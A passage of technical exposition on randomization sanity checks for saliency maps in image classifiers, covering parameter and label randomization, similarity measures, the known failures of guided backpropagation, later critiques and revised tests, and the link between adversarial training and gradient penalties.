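The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues began with the layer that produces the logits and worked down towards the image, so that more of the network became random at each step. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the trained network's map. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3, a classifier whose five best guesses include the right label 93.9% of the time, and randomized it in 17 blocks. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The results were the same whether they drew the random weights from a normal or a uniform distribution.

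The order of the steps matters because randomizing the top layer alone scrambles the logits, even though the lower layers still contain everything they learned about edges, textures and parts. A map that explains a logit should therefore change at the first step. The researchers also randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

### Comparing two maps in numbers

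The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several measures, because two maps can be alike in one respect and different in another.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. Sort the $n$ pixels of each map by score, and let $d_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

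The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values, and the choice can decide the result. For example, maps with the scores $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ and $(-4, 3, 2, 1)$ have identical absolute values, so their absolute rank correlation is 1. With signs, the first pixel drops from the highest rank to the lowest, and the correlation is $-0.2$. A heatmap of absolute values would not show that this pixel has changed from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

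For ImageNet photographs they added two measures that engineers had developed for ordinary images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window, here 5 pixels wide, over both maps. Within each window it compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

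The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 when the maps are identical. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes which way the edges in a map run. It divides the map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and tallies the directions in which brightness changes within each cell. The researchers correlated the tallies of the two maps.

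Comparing real maps of 50 photographs with random noise shows how unrelated maps score. The average scores for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were all within 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero means that two maps have something in common, but that may be the photograph.

### Which maps changed

The methods behaved very differently in the parameter test.

| Method | What happens to the map as layers become random |
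|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes sharply once the top layer is random, and looks like noise |
| SmoothGrad | Changes clearly, but some edges remain visible |
| Grad-CAM | Changes sharply once the top layer is random |
| Gradient times input | Still shows the object, while the signed rank correlation falls to about zero |
| Integrated gradients | Still shows the object, while the signed rank correlation falls to about zero |
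| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changes |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to combine the coarse regions of the first with the fine detail of the second. The entry for SmoothGrad follows *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which counts the method as passing but notes that its map becomes a noisy edge picture rather than pure noise. The textbook also notes that the outline of a bird stays visible in the gradient times input maps throughout the test.

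Adebayo and colleagues gave a medical example of the failure. They computed a guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age in months from bone X-rays, then randomized all of the network's weights and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor who saw the first map trace the bones could not conclude from it that the network had learned anatomy, because the map traced them with random weights too.

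The results for the two guided methods need a correction. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in regions where Grad-CAM gave no weight. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of guided map unchanged when early layers were randomized. They used an existing software package instead and found that guided backpropagation maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer. The failure is therefore real for the later layers, but the original pictures overstate it for the early ones. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example.

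The test soon became routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new vision transformer, using the absolute rank correlation, and found that the maps changed greatly when the model's weights were randomized. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the test. Researchers agree less about what a pass or a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the classification task itself can influence the outcome.

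### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case, since nobody would use one. The label test uses a network that was trained in the ordinary way, but on labels unrelated to the images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0. They then trained networks until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorizing the images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones.

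The researchers compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map of a handwritten 3 looks the same in both cases, it can't show that a network has learned what distinguishes a 3 from other digits. The researchers concluded that some methods are insensitive both to the network's weights and to the relationship between images and labels. A reviewer of the paper doubted part of this reasoning, because the features that help a network memorize an image might also help it classify one.

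### Why multiplying by the input keeps the object visible

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, simple arithmetic explains why the object remains. Take the linear classifier $S(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, and so is its SmoothGrad map. Integrated gradients with baseline $x'$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

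where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise. The integrated gradients map is the same noise multiplied by the photograph (measured from the baseline), so the photograph shows through.

Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving out the network. They kept an image $x$ fixed, replaced the gradients with two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. For handwritten digits, the structure of the image dominated the products.

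For example, suppose a digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 150 white pixels with the value 1 and 634 black pixels with the value 0. The black pixels score exactly zero in both products, whatever $u$ and $v$ are. The white pixels' scores in the two products are unrelated, but their absolute values all rank above those of the black pixels. The expected rank correlation between absolute scores is therefore about 0.985, even though $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. The signed correlation is about zero, because each white pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative in each product, independently of the other. In the parameter test, too, the map still looked like the object but the signed scores no longer agreed.

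Digits on a black background are the most favourable case for this effect, because most pixels in the image are exactly zero. One reviewer argued that the underlying problem is that these methods treat zero as special. In MNIST, zero means no ink, but in a photograph a black pixel is as much a part of the scene as a grey or white one.

### Why a random filter outlines edges

Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that many saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its picture of a bird can look like a convincing explanation of the label "bird". When they set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero, the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

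They explained the resemblance with a very small network. It slides a single filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, a step called sum pooling:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{p,q} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{pq}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{pq} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} w_{kl} \, x_{p-k,\, q-l}$$

Each pixel $x_{ij}$ away from the border contributes to nine positions. It enters position $(i+k, j+l)$ with the weight $w_{kl}$. The derivative passes only through active ReLUs. If $a_{pq}$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not, the gradient is

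$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\, j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

The image affects this gradient only by determining which units around the pixel are active. Suppose the pixel lies in a flat region, where all the surrounding pixels have the same brightness $c > 0$. Then $(w * x)$ equals $c$ times the sum of the nine weights at all nine positions. If the sum is positive, all nine units are active and the gradient equals the sum. If the sum is negative, none of the units are active and the gradient is zero. Neither value depends on $c$, so a dark wall and a white wall get the same gradient.

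At an edge, some of the nine units can be active and others inactive, which gives a different value. For example, if a filter's columns sum to $-2$, $1$ and $2$, in the order $l = -1, 0, 1$, and the image changes only from left to right, the filter's output at column $q$ is $-2x_{q+1} + x_q + 2x_{q-1}$. The table shows six columns around an edge where brightness jumps from 1 to 5. Brightness stays constant beyond these columns on both sides.

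| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit active? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Away from the edge, the gradient is 1 on both sides, although one side is five times as bright. Near the edge, it ranges from $-2$ to $3$. A heatmap would show an outline on a uniform background, and this result doesn't require the filter to have learned anything. A single filter misses some edges, however. If the brightness falls from 5 to 1 instead, every unit stays active and the gradient is 1 everywhere. Other random filters would detect that edge.

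One reviewer questioned whether this is a fault in the maps, because a network with one convolutional layer is a kind of edge detector. The objection seems right, since the gradient in the example is exactly correct and the network is more sensitive to some pixels near the edge. It also supports the main point, because it means that even an accurate map can outline an object the network has learned nothing about.

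The derivation doesn't apply directly to deep networks, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that a similar principle might hold there. Sum pooling gives every position the same weight. If the layer above had a random weight for each position, those weights would multiply the nine terms, and the gradient would vary from pixel to pixel even in a flat region. This helps explain why the plain gradient of a deep random network looks like noise. Guided backpropagation behaves differently because it discards negative signals.

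### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a random network. Their basic case has one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. Call the small patches of the image $y^{(j)}$ and the random filters $w^{(i)}$. The logit for class $k$ is

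$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} \sum_{i} V_{ij,k} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)} \cdot y^{(j)}\big)$$

where the $V_{ij,k}$ are the random weights of the top layer. Guided backpropagation returns to each patch a weighted sum of the filters that were active on it, and uses only the positive top weights:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k}) \; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)} \cdot y^{(j)} > 0\big] \; w^{(i)}$$

A filter is active only if it points partly in the same direction as the patch. The active filters also point sideways, but some lean one way and some the other, so over many filters the sideways parts cancel and only the direction of the patch remains. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average term in the sum is

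$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(V)\big] \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0] \, w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|} = \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Each patch therefore contributes a copy of itself, scaled to a standard size, and the overlapping copies approximately reproduce the photograph. The result also doesn't depend on the class $k$, because only the average of the positive top weights matters. The plain gradient uses $V$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(V)$. The average of $V$ is zero, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

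The argument requires enough filters for the averages to hold, and larger patches require more filters. Convolutional layers look at small patches, so recovery is easy. Using a photograph of a tabby cat, Nie and colleagues obtained a recognisable guided backpropagation map from a random convolutional network with 256 filters. A fully connected network, in which every unit sees the whole picture, produced noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller picture, its map was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

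Training does change the maps. In a VGG-16 (a 16-layer convolutional classifier) with random weights, guided backpropagation recovered the photograph in fine detail. In the trained VGG-16, it recovered only part of the photograph, because the trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues called this partial image recovery. The resulting map looked much like the output of an edge detector with some of the background missing.

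They then combined trained and random layers to find which ones affected the map most. With trained weights in all of the convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers above were trained or random. The early convolutional layers affected the map more than the late ones. These results agree with the correction by Sixt and colleagues, since a working implementation should produce a different map when the early filters are randomized.

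A map that hardly depends on the top layers can't depend much on the class either. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen logits across 10,000 images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both random and trained networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

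### Other methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the ordinary derivative with a different rule. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of them on three image classifiers (a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Seven produced maps that were insensitive to the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which propagates the difference between the network's activity on the image and on a reference image.

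For several of the methods that failed, they found a mathematical reason. These methods share out the logit among the units below it in proportion to each unit's positive contribution, and repeat this down to the pixels. Each layer then acts as a matrix without negative entries, and the map is a product of such matrices applied to a starting signal $r$:

$$M = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, r$$

Multiplying many non-negative matrices tends to make all the columns of the product point in the same direction. Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

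$$Z = \frac{1}{3} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, a signal that starts at the first unit gives $(0.667, 0.333)$ and one that starts at the second gives $(0.333, 0.667)$. After five layers, they give $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$. The class determines where the signal starts, but this has almost no effect on the map by the time the signal reaches the pixels. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product converges in this way under mild conditions. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, its maps converged too.

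For one such rule, Sixt and colleagues computed maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph in VGG-16. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, the total absolute difference over the whole picture was 0.000371. Over 200 ImageNet images, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the map for the correct class and the map for a random one was very close to 1 for the methods that failed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They thought people had overlooked the problem partly because most pictures in the standard data sets contain only one kind of object. If the only object is a cat, a map that always outlines the object seems to explain "cat" very well.

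This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose rule is not a fixed matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for both kinds of method. Each rule removes terms that point away from the activity in the layer below, so the signal lines up with that activity at every step and finally with the image. Random weights don't prevent this if they point in all directions about equally. When Zheng and colleagues instead set most of the top layers' weights to zero, the maps lost much of their content. They therefore dispute that these maps are insensitive to every change in the top layers. They also found that the maps of a trained VGG-16 matched the image less closely than those of a random one, which fits the partial recovery that Nie and colleagues had described.

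### What this means for comparing training methods

Suppose that a method gives the map $M_A$ for a network trained in the ordinary way, $M_B$ for one trained by a new method, and $M_R$ for a network of the same design with random weights. For any measure of distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(M_A, M_B) \le d(M_A, M_R) + d(M_R, M_B)$$

If two trained networks both produce maps close to a random network's, their maps must be close to each other, however much the networks differ. A map that barely changes when the network is randomized therefore can't show a difference due to training. Similar maps then aren't evidence that the networks have learned similar things.

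Guided backpropagation maps depend little on what the network's later layers have learned. If two networks shared their convolutional filters, but the layers above used the dog in one network and the lawn in the other, their maps would be nearly the same and would show whatever the shared filters respond to. When two networks give different maps, the cause is probably in the convolutional filters, and the difference is weak evidence of which patterns each network uses to choose a class.

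In maps made with integrated gradients or gradient times input, a visible outline of the object is not evidence of learning, because networks with random weights produce it too. Multiplying by the input can also affect measures of tidiness. For Bhusal and colleagues' standard networks, the maps' Gini index, a measure of sparsity, was 0.12 higher with integrated gradients than with the plain gradient on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The networks were the same, so the extra sparsity came from the attribution method, and the uneven brightness of the photographs probably contributed.

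This objection doesn't apply to most of the evidence offered for better features. Ross and Doshi-Velez, Tsipras and colleagues, and Bhusal and colleagues in their user study all presented plain gradient maps, which do depend on the trained weights. When two networks of the same design give clearly different gradient maps, training caused the difference. The randomization tests can't show whether training changed what the network relies on, made the map more accurate or reshaped the gradient.

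If the network designs differ, even plain gradient maps need a control. The smoothing block that Bhusal and colleagues added might make maps look smoother even before training. Computing maps for both designs with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from the block. The 2018 tests also don't cover attention rollout, which Kibria and Lafond used to compare caption training with label training, so rollout maps need their own randomization test.

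## What does passing or failing a randomization test prove?

Researchers soon used the similarity scores from randomization tests to rank saliency methods, assuming that the method whose maps change most explains the network best. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared this ranking with a test of faithfulness. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization test, did much better on this faithfulness test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the logit backward through the network, one layer at a time, in proportion to each unit's contribution.

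A photograph with blurred patches is unusual too, so we can't tell from this disagreement alone which test is at fault. But Binder and colleagues also found two reasons to distrust the randomization score.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance between two maps isn't negative, their expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. They proved the same for Spearman's rank correlation. A "saliency method" that ignored the network and filled each map with fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result on the randomization test, because its maps for the trained and randomized networks would be unrelated.

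The same effect distorts the scores of real methods. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern that doesn't depend on the weights at all, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and noise that differs from network to network, with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The correlation between the trained and the randomized network's maps is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

If the noise has four times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 0.2. If smoothing cuts the noise variance to a quarter of the pattern's, the correlation rises to 0.8, even though the pattern is still completely independent of the weights.

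Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is why gradient methods score so well on randomization tests. The plain gradient's pass is still valid. Its map is a fixed function of the image and the weights, so if the map changes when only the weights change, the new weights must be the cause. But the size of the change is no reason to prefer the gradient to a smoother method. For methods that use random sampling, such as SmoothGrad, researchers should also compute the map twice for the same network to see how much it varies by chance.

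### What survives when only the top layers are random

The original test randomizes the network from the logits downwards, so the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. At that stage the network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so an accurate map should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after $g$ is randomized. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomized the rest, the LRP maps showed a lake's surface and the grass as irrelevant and marked the outline of a fish, both before and after randomization.

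Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, with every large activation at least $K$ times every small one. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations' total contribution is positive, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

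$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right)$$

For $K = 10$ and sets of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. A region that strongly activates the trained filters will therefore probably still dominate a random logit, and an accurate map of that logit should highlight it. The proof covers only a single unit. For whole networks, the evidence is example maps and activation statistics.

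Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomized weights. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network's output had not changed much either.

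This defence has limits. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that randomizing only the top layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance. Some maps still looked much the same. The signs of the weights can explain both results. A strong activation keeps a large influence on a random logit, but its new weight is as likely to be negative as positive. An accurate signed map should therefore mark many of the same regions but change which of them count for or against the class. Taking absolute values hides that change, and Binder and colleagues consider the test especially misleading when researchers do this.

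The argument explains why accurate maps might keep highlighting the same regions. It doesn't explain Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation gives similar maps for different classes in a trained network. It also doesn't apply once every layer is random, because no trained filters remain.

### When the object is the only thing in the picture

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Yona and Greenfeld, starts with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each image contains only a digit, so a trained network relies on the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The correct map could then be almost the same for both networks, and the similarity would not be evidence for or against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a weaker form of this problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

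They describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use to test the maps. Their remedy is to consider several tasks $t$ for which the same image $x$ could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The original test is the special case with one ordinary task.

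For one of the new tasks, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another experiment, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps marked the object that determined its label. In the third experiment, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one picture in each pair determined the label. The fine-tuned network reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps marked only the relevant picture, while a random network's maps marked both.

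Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that requiring maps to depend on the network may be too weak a test to separate good methods from bad ones. They judged example maps by eye, without similarity scores. The networks may have learned different early filters for the different tasks, and guided backpropagation does depend on those filters. The experiments therefore show that its maps depend at least partly on the network, but not that they reflect what the later layers have learned.

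*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) interprets a failed test more narrowly. A failure shows that, for the combination of saliency method and task tested, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. This doesn't mean the method is insensitive to weights in general.

### The same test on text

The kind of input also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized both an Inception network for photographs and BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline.

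For photographs, the maps without the multiplication looked random once three layers had been randomized. The maps with it still showed the object, and their SSIM was about twice as high. For text, both versions had a median cosine similarity close to 0, where 1 means two maps have the same proportions and 0 means they are unrelated.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues trace the difference to how the two networks represent their inputs. Multiplying a gradient by a photograph leaves the photograph visible. BERT turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so researchers add up the products over the list to get one score per word:

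$$\text{score} = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j) \, g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the averaged gradient. After randomization, positive and negative products tend to cancel, and little of the input's own pattern is left.

The conclusion that maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for photographs is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers measured similarity with SSIM for photographs and cosine similarity for text, and averaged over only ten examples. They also computed rank correlations for photographs, which fell to about zero as soon as the top layer was randomized, with or without the multiplication. By that measure, the maps of photographs were about as sensitive as those of text.

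### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test itself. Their first version reduces the noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise $\eta_i$ to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each copy, and compares the average map of the trained network $f$ with that of the randomized network $\hat f$:

$$q = \rho\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x + \eta_i, f), \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x + \eta_i, \hat f) \right)$$

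Averaging maps over 50 noisy copies of each input strongly raised the similarity between maps before and after randomization for gradient-based methods, and barely changed it for guided backpropagation. This is expected if noise had made the gradient-based methods look better on the test than they should. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. Averaging plain gradients over noisy copies also produces a SmoothGrad map, so the result may not hold for the plain gradient map that a paper displays.

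The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

A map's entropy is low when most pixels have about the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a fully random network to give a more complex, less informative map, so their test measures the relative rise in entropy after randomization. A rise from 2 to 3, for example, gives a result of 0.5. A method that always outputs fresh noise has about the same entropy before and after randomization, so its result is near zero, which is an improvement on the original test. In the experiments, random maps scored lower than in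 the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP.

The entropy doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. If randomizing the network moved all the brightness from the dog to the lawn without changing the histogram, the result would be zero. This version therefore measures something narrower than sensitivity to the weights.

Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on the entropy test, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best across all networks and data sets. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that all of them pass if passing only requires that the weights have some effect. They also rated the tests for reliability by checking that results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. Over 16 settings, the average rating out of 1 was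 0.65 for the entropy version, 0.62 for the smoothed version and 0.61 for the original. The original was never the best, but the improvements over it were small and not always statistically significant.

The order of randomization made a clearer difference. When the researchers started with the layer nearest the image, similarity fell faster and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided backpropagation maps, which had barely changed in the original order, now changed when the weights were randomized. This supports the explanation that trained lower layers had kept the maps similar.

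### How researchers use the tests in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues, and instead reports the rank correlation of absolute scores and the correlation of edge directions (HOG). Noise lowers rank correlation too, so this change doesn't solve that problem. In the same paper's results for a vision transformer, the randomization score predicts faithfulness badly. The last column below gives the area under the curve of the network's output as the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels, so a lower number suggests a more faithful map.

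| Method | Rank correlation after randomization | Output as top pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.027 | 6.64 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 0.124 | 6.43 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.454 | 6.97 |

The gradient scores best on the randomization test and worst on pixel removal. The alpha-beta rule's maps keep the most structure after randomization, yet the rule is better than the gradient at finding important pixels. The researchers therefore warn that sensitivity to the parameters doesn't imply faithfulness.

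*Playing the Network Backward* also compared the paths by which each calculation passes credit back through the network, and found that they could change almost completely while the map kept much of its structure. So a saliency method can use the weights throughout its calculation but lose much of that information when it adds up the paths at each pixel. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, because a user sees only the map.

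Attention rollout, which Kibria and Lafond used, had a rank correlation of 0.120 in this test. That is fairly low, but the test didn't randomize the weights that compute attention, so the result doesn't show how rollout behaves when the whole network is random.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the same objections but keeps the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". The researchers randomized only the last three layers of a VGG-16, so the problem of trained lower layers fully applies. For their new LRP maps, only SSIM showed a change, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. They therefore relied on the measure that *Playing the Network Backward* had dropped.

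A saliency map can also change greatly while one similarity measure stays high. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared one kind of map before and after full randomization and found that the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear fail. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps whose scores are all positive. If two maps have an average score of 1 and unrelated variations with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$.

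*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses several measures to address the worry that its maps resemble edge pictures. After full randomization, the correlation on 100 ImageNet photographs was 0.278, and the overlap of the selected regions was 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the trained weights.

Other researchers still grade saliency methods by how much their maps change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and uses one minus the absolute correlation as a measure of fidelity (faithfulness). A noisier saliency method can score higher on this measure without being more faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists the randomization test under fidelity.

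### What a pass and a fail allow us to conclude

A saliency method can pass a randomization test and still point to the wrong pixels. Suppose a method passes, and we flip all of its maps from left to right. Flipping the trained and the random network's maps together leaves their rank correlation, SSIM and histogram entropy unchanged, so the flipped method also passes. But if a photograph has a dog on the left and lawn on the right, a map that marked the dog now marks the lawn.

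An accurate saliency method does not have to pass every randomization test. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, so accurate maps for the two can look alike. Failure is stronger evidence against a method when every layer is random, the picture contains several objects, and the maps are similar by more than one measure. Even then, the maps may be similar because the method multiplies its result by the photograph, not because its calculation ignores the weights.

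When comparing training methods, these excuses are of limited help because they support the saliency method but not the conclusion that training produced the object-shaped map.

A pass lets researchers treat maps as sensitive to the weights, at least for the networks and pictures they tested. It doesn't show that two trained networks rely on different parts of a picture whenever their maps differ. The test compares a working classifier with one that guesses, and a method's maps can change in response to that large difference yet miss a small shift in reliance from the lawn to the dog. The maps can also change when the weights change but the network's reliance on the lawn and the dog stays the same.

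## Why do adversarially trained networks give tidier maps?

Researchers have explained the effect of adversarial training on gradient maps in two ways. One explanation is based on the norm that limits the attack, and predicts maps with few bright pixels. The other is based on how few of the possible combinations of pixel values are photographs, and predicts maps that look like parts of photographs.

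### A small attack acts as a penalty on the gradient

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)$ be the input gradient of the loss. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$, so the attacker wants to make that product as large as the budget allows. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker moves every colour value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative, and the gains add up to $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation is parallel to $g$ and gains $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. In general,

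$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x + \delta, y) = L(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \, \|g\|_q + O(\epsilon^2), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives a short proof that the error is of order $\epsilon^2$, so halving a small $\epsilon$ cuts the error to about a quarter.

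With a small budget, adversarial training is therefore close to standard training plus a penalty on the gradient. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty is nearly the same as Ross and Doshi-Velez's, which squares the norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 by training some networks on attacked images and others with the matching gradient penalty. At matching strengths, the two groups had almost the same gradient sizes, accuracy and vulnerability to attack, even when the training attacks took several steps.

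The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, but a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a logit. The two are related by

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big( p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y] \big) \nabla_x S_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$. As the network becomes certain of the right label, all the weights in this sum go to zero. Training can therefore lower the penalty on an easy image without changing the logit's gradient, so the penalty's effect on the map is indirect.

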